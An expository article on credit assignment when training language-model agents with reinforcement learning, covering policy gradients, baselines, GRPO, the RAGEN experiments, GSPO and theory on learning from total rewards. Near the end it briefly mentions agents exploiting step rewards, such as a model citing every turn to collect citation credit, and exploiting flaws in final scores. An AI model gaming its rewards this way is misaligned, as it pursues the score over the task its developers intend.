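# Assigning reward across interdependent actions in language-model agents

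## Why one reward is hard to divide among dependent actions

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, a scoring rule grades the result, and an algorithm adjusts the program to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Developers now use it to train language-model agents, in which a language model works on a task over many steps, such as searching the web, running code or writing to a user. The agent usually receives one score, at the end of the task. The credit assignment problem is to work out how much each step contributed to that score.

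Marvin Minsky posed the credit-assignment problem in 1961, while writing about machines that learn games such as chess, where a single win or loss follows a vast number of decisions. He observed that splitting the credit equally works only when the decisions are largely independent.

An agent's decisions are rarely independent. A search query is useful only if the agent reads the results, and a summary can be no better than the pages that earlier queries found.

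### The agent loop and its single score

At each step, a language-model agent reads the task and all earlier outputs and replies, then produces an action, which is one complete output such as a message, a search query or a tool call. An action consists of many tokens, the word fragments that the model generates one at a time. A user, a tool or another part of the environment then replies, and the action and its reply make one turn. This repeats until the agent gives a final answer or runs out of turns. A trajectory is the whole sequence of actions and replies in one attempt. The policy is the model seen as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action, and training changes those probabilities.

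An outcome reward is one score for the final result. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems*, write it as a function of the answer at the end of the trajectory and a reference answer, so it does not score the steps in between. It requires tasks with known answers and a reliable way to compare answers, but no expert solutions. A designer can add step rewards, which score single actions before the final result counts, but then someone has to decide what a good intermediate step looks like. This is often hard for tool use because, as Zhang (2026) points out in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, the worth of a search depends on what it returns.

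The same survey reports that agent trajectories run from 10 to more than 100 turns and routinely contain 100,000 to 500,000 tokens or more. A written solution to a mathematics problem contains about 500 to 30,000 tokens, and in both cases the outcome reward is one number.

### Guess or ask

Suppose an assistant receives an ambiguous request. It can guess what the user meant and answer at once, which succeeds with probability 0.4, or it can ask a clarifying question. If it asks, the user replies, and the assistant then either uses the reply, which succeeds with probability 0.9, or ignores it, which succeeds with probability 0.3. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

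Let q be the probability that the assistant uses a reply once it has one. Asking is then worth

0.9q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.6q,

and guessing is worth 0.4. Asking beats guessing only when q exceeds 1/6. For an assistant with q = 0.1, asking is worth 0.36, which is 0.04 less than guessing. With q = 0.5 it is worth 0.60, which is 0.2 more. The question has the same wording in both cases and draws the same reply from the user. Only the assistant's later habits differ, and they are enough to turn a bad action into a good one.

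Later actions also depend on earlier ones, because they start from the situation those actions created. The assistant could give the answer that succeeds nine times in ten only because it had asked the question. If it had guessed instead, it would have had no reply to use. Attempts without a question therefore can't reward or improve the assistant's skill at using replies.

Both directions appear in a short formula. Let p be the probability of asking. The expected reward is

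J = 0.4(1 − p) + p(0.3 + 0.6q).

J changes at the rate 0.6q − 0.1 as p rises and at the rate 0.6p as q rises, so each slope depends on the other probability. When q = 0.1, the slope for asking is negative. An assistant that follows it will ask less often, which reduces the slope for using replies. If it asks only one time in fifty, the slope for using replies is 0.012, and training may well settle on guessing, with a success rate of 0.4, although asking and using the reply would give 0.9. The outcome depends a good deal on the starting point. With p = 0.5, the slope for using replies is 0.3, so q would probably pass 1/6, above which the slope for asking is positive, long before the assistant stopped asking.

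Experiments with real models show something similar, with complications. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) tested a model with 7 billion parameters on questions about financial tables, scoring the overlap between its answers and the correct ones. The model scored 0.312 when it answered directly and 0.177 when a prompt forced it to ask a clarifying question first. Some of that loss came from forcing the model to ask when it had no need to, rather than from using replies badly, since only 16% of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous. On another dataset, where 79% are ambiguous, forced asking did slightly better than answering directly, with 7.6% exact matches against 5.8%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded both the decision to ask and the usefulness of the reply raised the score on the financial questions to 0.795. Asking does not account for all of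 that improvement, because fine-tuning on example conversations alone produced a model that scored 0.581 without ever asking.

Grading each action on its own tends to undervalue actions that help only later, such as clarifying questions. In ordinary preference training, human raters compare candidate replies to a conversation without seeing what comes next. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this is why models guess so readily, since a complete but presumptuous answer looks better than a question. They simulated the user's reply and the model's next answer, then preferred whichever first message led to the right result for more users. Across three base models, this raised answer quality by 4 to 5% over the standard labels. The gain is modest and comes from short factual questions with simulated users,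 but it supports the view that a question's value depends on the turns after it.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test of how earlier actions affect later ones. They gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers and asked them to keep a running sum as new words arrived, a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They then edited the record of the model's earlier answers to contain a chosen share of mistakes. Even when the record had no mistakes, accuracy at the hundredth turn was below its starting level because of the task's length. Accuracy fell further as the share of planted mistakes rose. Larger models were no less prone to this further drop, but models that reason in writing before they answer were mostly unaffected. A later paper, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), repeats that finding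 in its review of earlier work and cites a separate study in which models that took a wrong turn in a conversation did not recover. Written reasoning may therefore keep an agent from copying its own errors, but it does not undo the effects of earlier actions, such as deleting the wrong file.

### How one reward can train every action

The standard way to learn from such a score is the policy gradient, the direction in which to change the policy so that the expected reward rises fastest. OpenAI's *Part 3*, the policy-optimization chapter of its Spinning Up course, derives it in a few steps. Write θ for the adjustable numbers inside the model, τ for a trajectory, P(τ) for its probability under the current policy, and R(τ) for its return, the total reward it earns. With an outcome reward, the return is just the final score. The quantity to raise is the average return:

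J(θ) = Σ P(τ) R(τ), summed over all possible trajectories.

A small change in θ does not alter the score of any particular trajectory. It alters only how often that trajectory occurs. Writing ∇ for the rate of change with respect to θ, this gives

∇J = Σ ∇P(τ) R(τ).

In this form the sum is useless in practice, because nobody can list every trajectory. But the derivative of log x is 1/x, so ∇P(τ) equals P(τ) ∇log P(τ), and the sum becomes an average over trajectories that the agent actually produces:

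∇J = average of [ ∇log P(τ) × R(τ) ].

It remains to find ∇log P(τ). The probability of a trajectory is a product of the policy's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each reply. A logarithm turns the product into a sum. The environment's terms do not contain θ, so they drop out, and only the policy's own terms remain. With a for an action and s for everything the agent has seen before it,

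∇J = average of [ Σ ∇log π(a | s) × R(τ) ], summed over the actions in the trajectory.

This method runs the agent, takes the final score, and raises the probability of every action in proportion to that score. All the actions, and all the tokens within them, get the same multiplier. The derivation doesn't require knowing which action deserved the reward.

That this works is easier to believe after a check against the example. For the choice between asking and guessing, ∇log π with respect to p is 1/p when the assistant asks and −1/(1 − p) when it guesses. Asking happens with probability p and then earns 0.3 + 0.6q on average; guessing happens with probability 1 − p and earns 0.4. The average of the products is

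p × (1/p) × (0.3 + 0.6q) − (1 − p) × (1/(1 − p)) × 0.4 = 0.6q − 0.1,

which is exactly the slope found earlier by direct calculation. The same sum for the later choice gives 0.6p. So the full return, handed to every action without discrimination, yields a correct estimate of how to improve the expected total, and the dependence between the two actions is already in it. The estimate is correct for small changes around the present policy. At q = 0.1 it points away from asking, rightly, and contains no hint that asking would pay once the assistant had learned to use replies.

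A second limit is noise. An assistant that asks and then ignores the reply still succeeds three times in ten, and after each such success the update makes ignoring replies more likely. Only averaging over many attempts corrects this. When p = q = 0.5, the true slope for asking is 0.2, but the estimate from a single attempt has a standard deviation of 1.4, seven times the slope. Averaging about 49 attempts reduces the typical error to the size of the slope. Longer trajectories generally make the estimate noisier relative to the signal, though it is unclear by how much. Zhang puts the signal-to-noise ratio per action at roughly a hundred times worse in a task of 100 turns than in a task of one turn, but elsewhere cautions that no universal multiplier follows from length alone. The caution seems right, since the noise also depends on how the updates for different actions vary together and on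 what the algorithm subtracts from the reward.

### Subtracting a baseline and dropping earlier rewards

The amount usually subtracted is a baseline, the score expected beforehand. An attempt then counts as good if it scores above the baseline, and one that scores close to it changes the model little. Subtracting a baseline reduces the noise in the gradient estimate without changing its average. The average stays the same because, in any situation s, the sum of π(a | s) ∇log π(a | s) over all possible actions is zero. Each term equals ∇π(a | s), so the sum is the gradient of the total probability, which is always 1. Multiplying by a baseline b(s) still gives zero, provided that b does not depend on which action the agent took. In the example, subtracting 0.5, the average reward at p = q = 0.5, reduces the standard deviation from 1.4 to just under 1, so about 24 attempts give the same precision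 as 49 without the baseline. GRPO, a widely used training method, uses the average score of several attempts at the same task as its baseline.

The best-known baseline is the value of a situation, V(s), which is the average return when the agent continues from s under its current policy. Q(s, a) is the average return when the agent takes action a in s and then follows that policy. The advantage of the action is Q(s, a) − V(s). At p = q = 0.5, the value at the start is 0.5, so asking has an advantage of +0.1 and guessing has an advantage of −0.1. The earlier figures, −0.04 and +0.2, compared asking directly with guessing, whereas the advantage compares each action with the assistant's usual mixture of the two. Once the user has replied, the value is 0.6, and using the reply has an advantage of +0.3.

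A further proof in OpenAI's *Extra Material* shows that replacing the observed return with Q leaves the average update unchanged. In principle, this allows finer training signals, because Q can be estimated either with a critic, a model that predicts the final reward from partway through, or by sampling new continuations from that point. The proof covers only the true Q, so any error in the estimate carries over into the update.

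Baselines do not remove every kind of luck. Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Alice, a beginner who plays a football match badly but wins because of a strong teammate she has never met. The update makes all her mistakes more likely. An ordinary baseline does not help, because she could not have known before the match how good the teammate was. They add the teammate's skill to the baseline afterwards, which is legitimate because Alice's play did not cause it. By the same condition, a baseline for the assistant's decision to ask may include how hard the request later turned out to be, but not the user's reply, which exists only because the assistant asked.

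The zero-sum argument also shows which rewards the algorithm can ignore when it credits an action. Suppose the designer adds a small step reward for a well-formed first message. That reward is already fixed when the assistant chooses whether to use the reply, so, like a baseline, it averages to zero when multiplied by the update for that choice. It adds only noise, so the algorithm can drop it and credit each action only with the rewards that come after it. OpenAI's *Extra Material* gives the proof and explains why it fails for later rewards. The policy sets the probabilities of a choice given what has already happened, but knowing what happened afterward changes those probabilities. At q = 0.5, for example, the assistant uses half of the replies it gets, but it used the reply in three quarters of the attempts that succeeded after a question. A later reward therefore carries information about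 the action, and removing it changes the training objective. With a pure outcome reward, the algorithm can't drop anything, because the only reward comes after every action.

### Three questions under the word credit

So far, "credit" has meant the share of the training signal that an action receives. Researchers also use the word for two other quantities. The table gives all three for a single attempt in which the assistant asked, used the reply and succeeded, again with p = q = 0.5.

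| Question | Asking | Using the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Which update improves the policy? (advantage) | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| What would this attempt have lost with the other action? | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| What share of the gain over guessing is fairly this action's? | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The advantage is based on average returns under the current policy, and even a good policy can leave unclear which actions contributed to the outcome. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) describes a task in which the first action alone decides the outcome. Every later action is then optimal, whatever it is, yet none of them contributed anything. The survey describes a trade-off between definitions of credit without settling on one. Measures of cause and effect are more informative and hold up better when the task changes, but they are much harder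 to learn from experience than average returns.

The second row concerns a single attempt, including its luck. Mesnard and colleagues distinguish "what would happen if", which can be answered by making fresh attempts, from "what would have happened if", which holds the circumstances of the actual attempt fixed. The answer to the second question depends on what counts as circumstances. The 0.6 in the table is based on the assumption that a guess's luck would have been independent of the luck in the actual attempt. If instead a single hidden level of difficulty determines the outcome in every branch, any request easy enough for a guess is also easy enough for an informed answer. The success is then evidence that the request was easy, so a guess would have succeeded four times in nine, and the loss is about 0.56.

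Logs of past attempts may not even be enough to tell whether an action helped or hurt. Zhang constructs a case in which a hidden coin toss determines which of two actions the agent takes, and the reward is always 1. The log would be the same whether the first action were better by half a point on average or worse by half a point, because it doesn't record what the other action would have earned on the same toss. A developer can avoid this problem by rerunning the agent from the point before the action and trying both actions, but the comparison is sound only if the developer can restore everything that affects the outcome, including the parts of the environment that the text does not record.

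The fair shares in the last row should add up to the total gain, a requirement that the other two rows do not have. Asking the question and using the reply together raise the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.9, a gain of 0.5. Removing the question lowers the chance by 0.5, and removing the use of the reply lowers it by 0.6. If each action were credited with the loss from removing it, the credits would total 1.1, more than twice the gain. The table's figures are Shapley values, which average an action's added value over every order in which the actions could join the group, and they sum to 0.5.

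Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) combine the second and third questions in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*. They measure how the return of an actual trajectory would have changed if some of its actions had been replaced, then divide that effect by the Shapley rule. In their test case, an agent acting at random first picks one of two branches. On one branch its last action decides whether it gets the reward, and on the other a coin toss does. The average reward is 0.5 on both branches, so the advantage of the first choice is zero. Zero is correct for the next small update, because a random agent gains nothing by switching branches. But their measure gives more credit to choosing the branch where the last action matters, since only there can the agent learn to get more reward. They prove that training on this credit leaves the best policy unchanged. Their experiments use small, fully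 enumerable environments and no language models, so it is still unknown how well the method works for language-model agents.

Other rules besides Shapley's are also defensible. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) compares ways of sharing blame among several decision-makers. Blaming each one for its marginal contribution can assign more blame than there is. Shapley values always add up to the total, but they can violate a condition linking a decision-maker's blame to its performance. A third rule, average participation, meets a version of that condition and never assigns too much blame, but its shares may not add up to the total.

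## A single reward for the whole trajectory: GRPO and the RAGEN experiments

The simplest approach to credit assignment is a trajectory-level reward, which trains every action in an attempt on the same number. The best-known method of this kind is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) to train a model on mathematics problems.

### How GRPO works

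An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), takes its baseline from a critic. For a language model, the critic is typically a second model of similar size, which uses a lot of memory. It is also hard to train, because usually only the last token of an answer receives a score. GRPO gets its baseline from repeated attempts instead:

1. The model makes G attempts at the same task, and a scoring rule gives each attempt a reward.
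2. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward.
3. In the original version, it then divides by the group's standard deviation. Some later versions skip this step.
4. It uses the result as the advantage of every token that the model produced in that attempt. A positive advantage makes those tokens more likely and a negative one makes them less likely.

If four attempts earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5, and subtracting it leaves +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5. The standard deviation is also 0.5, so dividing by it gives +1, −1, −1 and +1.

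Suppose these are attempts by the assistant that can guess or ask. In the first, it asked, used the reply and succeeded. In the second, it guessed and failed. In the third, it asked, used the reply and failed. In the fourth, it asked, ignored the reply and succeeded by luck. Asking receives +1, −1 and +1, so it becomes more likely. Using the reply receives +1 and −1, which cancel, while ignoring it receives +1. Training on this group therefore pushes the assistant toward ignoring replies, and only averaging over many groups corrects that.

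The group mean works as a baseline even though it includes the reward of the attempt being evaluated, and a baseline is supposed to be independent of the action taken. Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that subtracting the group mean gives exactly (G − 1)/G times the result of subtracting the mean of the other attempts, so only the step size changes. For the first attempt above, the other three rewards average 1/3, the difference is 2/3, and three quarters of that is 0.5.

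Dividing by the standard deviation changes what the method optimizes by giving extra weight to tasks that the model almost always fails or almost always solves. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this a difficulty bias. On a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick calculate that the division raises the share of the training signal from these problems from 13.9% to 24.7%. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* also objects to the original formula's division by answer length, which makes a failed answer of 1,000 tokens lower the probability of each token only a tenth as strongly as a failed answer of 100 tokens. This is a drawback for agents, because their failed attempts can be very long.

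If all four attempts fail, the mean is 0, every difference is 0, and the group gives no training signal. The same happens when all four succeed. If a model solves a task with probability p, a group of G attempts has no signal with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. At one success in twenty, 66% of groups of eight have no signal, and Bay and Yearick put the figure at 44% across the whole problem collection. Larger groups help but take more compute. At one success in twenty, a group needs 69 attempts to get 95% of the signal that an unlimited group would give, compared with 11 for a task that the model solves half the time. A variant called DAPO discards groups with no signal and samples more tasks to replace them. This avoids wasted updates, but the model still learns nothing from a group of failures in which one attempt went wrong only at the last action.

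### How irrelevant actions add noise

Suppose a trajectory consists of T independent choices between options A and B, each option has probability 1/2, and only the first choice decides whether the attempt succeeds. Each choice has its own parameter, which sets the probability p of picking A through the logistic function. The gradient of the log-probability of the agent's choice with respect to that parameter is y − p, where y is 1 if the agent picked A and 0 if it picked B. Since p is 1/2, the gradient is always +1/2 or −1/2. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so after subtracting the expected reward of 1/2, it is also +1/2 or −1/2.

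The update for each choice is the product of these two numbers. For the first choice, the signs always agree because success means picking the right option there, so the product is always 1/4. For every other choice, the signs agree half the time, so the product is either +1/4 or −1/4 and averages zero.

One trajectory thus has a signal of 1/4, whose square is 1/16, and T − 1 noise terms, each with a variance of 1/16. Averaging over N trajectories divides the noise variance by N and leaves the signal unchanged, so the noise variance equals the squared signal when N = T − 1. With T = 20, this takes 19 trajectories, or 39 without the baseline. An algorithm designed with the information that only the first choice matters would need one trajectory.

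The noise in this example grows in proportion to length because every added choice is an independent fair coin flip with its own parameter. Other assumptions give very different results. If the agent picked the same option 99 times in 100 at each of the 19 irrelevant choices, their combined noise variance would be only three quarters of the squared signal, and one trajectory would be enough. If instead all T choices exercised a single skill with one shared parameter, and the reward counted how many were right, the noise variance would be 2(1 − 1/T) times the squared signal, so two trajectories would be enough at any length.

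Real agents mix these cases because a language model uses the same parameters for all its actions and many of its tokens are nearly certain. This supports Zhang's caution against a universal multiplier for length, though formal learning bounds can provide more information about the worst case.

### The RAGEN experiments

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, trained small agents on whole-trajectory rewards and recorded how the training broke down. They used four tasks.

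| Task | What the agent does | Result of basic training |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit | Picks one of two named options, once. One always pays 0.15; the other pays 1 a quarter of the time | Early gains, then collapse |
| Sokoban | Pushes a box onto a target in a grid and cannot pull it back | Early gains, then collapse |
| Frozen Lake | Crosses slippery ice, where a move goes the intended way one time in three | Collapse with PPO, more stable with GRPO |
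| WebShop | Searches a simulated shop and buys a product that fits a request | Steady improvement |

The team used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion parameters for the first three tasks and 3 billion for WebShop, and trained them with both GRPO and PPO. Each round of training used eight starting situations with 16 attempts at each, and an attempt lasted at most five turns. The reward was the total over the trajectory, which in Sokoban includes a penalty of 0.1 for every move and a bonus for finishing.

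The RAGEN paper calls the recurring failure an "echo trap". Early in the Bandit runs, the model wrote varied arguments about what the option names, Dragon and Phoenix, might suggest about their payoffs. By step 150 it was writing near-copies of one sentence saying it would pick Dragon, without giving a reason. The spread of rewards among attempts at the same task often shrank before performance fell. In Frozen Lake with PPO, the spread dropped sharply at step 40, while the average reward held up until about step 90. The size of the gradient spiked when performance collapsed, and after those spikes a run was unlikely to recover.

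The main remedy was to train only on the starting situations where the agent's results varied most. With PPO on Frozen Lake, keeping the most variable 75% extended stable training from 100 steps to 140, and keeping 50% prevented the collapse. GRPO benefited less. The full set of remedies, called StarPO-S, keeps only 25% by default and adds a critic. It also drops the penalty for drifting from the original model and allows larger increases in the probability of successful tokens.

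StarPO-S delayed collapse and raised success rates, but only to 20.3% on Sokoban and 21.8% on Frozen Lake. Supervised training on solutions computed by a search program reached 74.6% and 23%. The large gap on Sokoban suggests that the difficulty was in finding good behaviour by trial and error, since a small model could learn it from examples.

### Whether the shared reward caused the collapse

Wang and colleagues suspect that the reward was at least partly responsible. In the multi-turn tasks, a late reward for the whole trajectory often fails to distinguish sound reasoning from lucky trial and error. They show a Sokoban attempt in which the model pushed the box onto its target and earned a positive final reward, although its written reasoning about the board was confused. Over 200 steps of Sokoban training, the average reasoning passage shrank from 307 tokens to about 90.

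The RAGEN experiments do not isolate the effect of sharing one reward across turns. Training collapsed even on Bandit, which has only one turn and so no credit to divide among turns. PPO also collapsed, although its critic can give different tokens different advantages, and on Frozen Lake it was less stable than GRPO. Training went well on WebShop, which has several turns and the same shared reward. The closest experiment to a direct test was a Sokoban run that computed advantages for turns as well as tokens. This improved performance, but the run covered only one small model on one task. Settings unrelated to credit also had large effects. For example, allowing six moves per turn instead of one raised success on Sokoban from 12% to 34%.

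In *RAGEN-2*, a follow-up by an overlapping team, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) support a different explanation. They argue that training degrades when attempts at the same task all earn about the same reward. The reward then provides little training signal, but the training objective also contains terms that keep the model near its starting point and its outputs varied, which stay at full strength. These terms don't depend on the task, so the model's reasoning drifts toward text that would fit any task, and a group of attempts with similar rewards can do damage as well as waste computation.

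To test this, they sorted Sokoban puzzles by the spread of their rewards and trained four copies of a 3-billion-parameter model, each on one quarter of the puzzles. From the widest spread to the narrowest, the success rates were 21.1%, 19.5%, 10.7% and 11.0%. Dropping low-spread tasks, without dividing the reward among actions, raised GRPO's best result on Sokoban from 12.1% to 21.1% but lowered it on Frozen Lake from 70.9% to 67.9%.

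Groups whose rewards are almost identical may be a particular problem for GRPO. Suppose that three failed Sokoban attempts score −1.0 and a fourth, which also failed but made one move fewer, scores −0.9. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the fourth attempt an advantage of +1.73, the same as a lone success among three failures would receive. This large training signal mostly teaches the agent to fail in fewer moves.

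The two papers provide better evidence about the effects of too little difference in reward between attempts than about the effects of not crediting individual actions within an attempt. Giving every action the same credit may still have contributed, since it adds noise, but these tasks are too short to show how much it would matter over dozens of turns.

### Clipping and probability ratios for the whole sequence

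GRPO shares the advantage across a whole attempt but still makes one correction token by token. Developers usually split a large batch of attempts into several updates, so after the first update the model is no longer quite the one that produced the data. GRPO compensates by multiplying each token's update by a ratio, the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the old one, and by clipping, which ignores tokens whose ratio has moved too far. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, object that such ratios correct a mismatch only when averaged over many samples, and that each position in a text supplies just one. The ratios then add noise that builds up with length. Their method, GSPO, uses one ratio for the whole response, on the principle that the unit of correction should match the unit of reward:

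s = (probability of the response now / probability when sampled)^(1/length).

The exponent makes s a kind of average per token, so s can be compared across responses of different lengths. GSPO clips the entire response if s falls outside a narrow range, roughly 0.9997 to 1.0004 in the GSPO experiments.

In training on mathematics and programming, GSPO clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO and still learned more from the same amount of computation. It also stayed stable on a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some of its parts for each token. An update to such a model can change which parts are active, making token ratios swing widely. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) reports nearly identical learning curves with and without the sequence-level weights, which suggests that the benefit comes mostly from the clipping rather than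 the weights.

*Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that clipping whole trajectories discards sound tokens along with the rest, and that an average can hide a large local shift. For example, if the probability of one token in a 1,000-token response rises by 35%, s moves by only 0.0003, which is within the clipping range. Zheng and colleagues did not test agents with many turns, but they offer a variant for that setting that lets each token have its own advantage.

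### Longer tasks

The 2026 evidence on long-running agents is mixed. *ACLArena* (2026), which trains agents on one task after another, uses GSPO at every stage and describes it as substantially more stable than token-level methods over long trajectories. This shows that researchers still train agents at the trajectory level, but it is not a comparison with finer-grained credit assignment.

Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Credit*, make that comparison on questions that require many searches. One baseline is ordinary GRPO. Another, SUPO, has the model summarize its history when the text grows too long and then continue from the summary. SUPO gives every token in every segment, including the summaries, the same advantage, so nobody has to define a good summary. Their method, Self-Credit, also uses summaries, but has the model cite the earlier turns that mattered and gives those turns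 more weight.

On the BrowseComp-Plus benchmark, Self-Credit raised accuracy by 37.0 points for an 8-billion-parameter model and 36.2 points for a 32-billion-parameter model. It beat the strongest competing method by 8.5 and 5.6 points, respectively, so it led both shared-reward methods by at least that much. SUPO also summarizes, so summarizing alone can't explain the lead. However, the test set has only 83 questions, so these margins amount to about seven and five questions.

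Zhang considers a single score per trajectory crude but workable for shorter trajectories, and less informative as turns accumulate. The experiments fit that view, though the starting success rate also seems to matter. Training worked without trouble on WebShop, where the untrained model already did fairly well. On a long task that the model almost never completes, most groups contain only trajectories with the same score, so they provide no learning signal. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, has moved from GRPO back to a critic for long agent tasks.

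Even so, the shared reward is hard to replace because it needs only a way to score the final result, with no steps to label and no critic to train. It also makes no assumption about how actions combine, whereas Self-Credit assumes that turns contribute independently to the outcome, which is rarely true of an agent's searches. The shared reward also avoids step scores, which an agent can exploit. Yin and colleagues note that a model rewarded for its own citations could cite every turn, and they had to compare citations across successful and failed attempts to limit this. With a single reward, an agent can still exploit flaws in the final score, but it gains nothing from actions that only look useful.

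## What theory says about learning from total scores

Training on whole-trajectory rewards can go badly because the rewards contain too little information or because the algorithm uses them poorly. Learning theorists separate these causes by working out how many trajectories any learner would need. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that, under certain conditions, having only total rewards instead of a reward for every step increases that number by at most a factor that is polynomial, rather than exponential, in the trajectory's length. One of these conditions is hard to meet when the learner is a language model.

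### Fitting step rewards to totals

The result concerns offline learning, in which the learner has a fixed log of trajectories from an earlier policy and cannot try anything new. Each trajectory has H steps, where H stands for horizon. At each step the agent is in a state s, takes an action a and earns a reward r*(s, a). The log contains the states, the actions and the total reward R, which lies between 0 and 1, but not the step rewards. The method fills them in:

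1. Split the log into two halves.
2. On the first half, find the function r̂ whose step rewards add up most closely to the recorded totals, by minimizing the sum of (r̂(s₁, a₁) + … + r̂(s_H, a_H) − R)² over the trajectories.
3. Use r̂ to supply the missing step rewards in the second half.
4. Run any offline algorithm that requires step rewards.

Suppose an agent takes two steps, choosing A or B at each, and the reward for the second step depends only on the second choice. The log contains AA with a total of 0.5, AB with 0.7 and BA with 0.6. Choosing B instead of A adds 0.1 at the first step and 0.2 at the second, so BB must total 0.8, although the log has no example of it.

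The method leaves the reward for each step uncertain. Splitting AA's total into 0.3 and 0.2 fits the log as well as splitting it into 0.1 and 0.4. A learner can still rank policies, because any amount added to one step's reward is subtracted from the other's on every trajectory.

Their Theorem 1 bounds the error. If the true reward function is among the candidates, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy π satisfies

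|J_r̂(π) − J(π)| ≤ constant × H^(3/2) × √( C_sa × log(|𝓡|/δ) / n ).

Here J(π) is the policy's true average total, J_r̂(π) is its average total according to the fitted rewards, n is the number of logged trajectories and |𝓡| is the number of candidate reward functions. C_sa measures how well the log covers the policy's behaviour. To guarantee an error of at most ε, n must grow in proportion to H³C_sa/ε², so doubling the trajectory length H multiplies the required n by eight if coverage stays the same. Because the learner chooses its policy after fitting the rewards, the log must cover every policy it might choose. A more cautious variant, which ranks policies by their worst plausible value, needs good coverage only of the best policy.

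### Covering steps and covering trajectories

State-action coverage, C_sa, is the largest ratio, over all steps, states and actions, of the new policy's probability of reaching a state and taking an action there to the logging policy's probability of doing the same. Trajectory coverage, C_traj, is the largest such ratio for whole trajectories.

C_traj can be much larger than C_sa. Suppose a task has 20 yes-or-no choices, the state is just the step number, and the logging policy flips a coin at each step. For a new policy that always picks yes, C_sa is 2, because the logging policy picks yes half the time at each step. C_traj is 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, because only about one logged trajectory in a million consists entirely of yes.

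The smaller number is enough, which is surprising because the fitted rewards could be too high early on and too low later, so that the errors cancel on logged trajectories but not under the new policy. Jia and colleagues rule this out with the Markov property, which means that what happens after a state does not depend on how the agent reached it. The log therefore joins many beginnings to many endings at the same state. Errors that cancel in one combination would show up in another, so if the errors in the totals are small, all common beginnings must have nearly equal errors, and so must all common endings.

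### When the state is the whole conversation

If the state is the entire history that a language-model agent reads before acting, the last state and action contain the whole trajectory, so C_sa is at least as large as C_traj. Since it can never exceed C_traj, the two are equal. In the example with 20 choices, C_sa rises from 2 to 1,048,576. The prediction for BB also fails, because the second step starts from a different state after A than after B.

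Jia and colleagues acknowledge this when they apply their result to direct preference optimization, which trains a model on comparisons between pairs of responses. They write that state-action coverage "essentially reduces to" trajectory coverage when each action is a token appended to the text. They expect larger savings in settings such as robotics, where different histories can lead to the same state.

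The equivalence between total and step rewards still holds formally, but it is of little use. In the worst case, the guarantee for learning from step rewards also depends on C_sa, so both guarantees become equally weak. The fitted rewards may also give no credit to early actions. When the state is the whole history, a reward function that assigns the entire outcome to the last step and zero to all the others fits every total perfectly. The learning algorithm must then trace the outcome back to earlier actions without help from the fitted rewards. Jia and colleagues suggest that any practical gap between the two kinds of supervision probably comes from algorithms rather than missing information, but their theorem does not establish this for language-model agents.

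Coverage may be less of a problem if the new policy stays close to the old one. *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025) proposes a training method for language-model reasoning and proves a sharper version of the cancellation argument, using an average measure of mismatch instead of the largest ratio. Suppose the old policy picks yes half the time at each of 20 steps and the new one picks it 60% of the time. The largest ratio for a whole trajectory is 1.2²⁰, about 38, but the average ratio under the new policy is 1.04²⁰, about 2.2. Small updates can therefore be safe even when no two trajectories share a state. A short summary of the history could also serve as the state, but only if the rewards, the replies and the policy's choices depend on nothing else in the history.

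According to *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026), learning from outcomes is hard when the starting model rarely produces a complete correct sequence, whereas step rewards require only that it be reasonably likely to produce the next correct token. For example, a model that gets each of 50 steps right nine times in ten completes all 50 only about once in 194 attempts, but step rewards can also guide it in the attempts that fail.

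*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) claims a more moderate advantage for step labels, roughly a factor of n/log n for a chain of n steps. It counts labelled examples and assumes that no step is redundant, whereas Jia and colleagues count trajectories and assume coverage. Its experiment on 20-step chains found a 6.7-fold saving, which is consistent with both theories because a polynomial bound allows a gap of this size.

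### The price of one label

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculate more exactly how much extra data is needed to learn from total rewards. They let each step reward range from 0 to 1, so the total can reach H, and they measure the error ε on the scale of the total. With total rewards, about H⁴C_sa/ε² trajectories are enough, and they prove that some tasks with good coverage require about H⁴/ε². An earlier lower bound for learning with step rewards is H³/ε², so they conclude that having only totals increases the data requirement by a factor of H.

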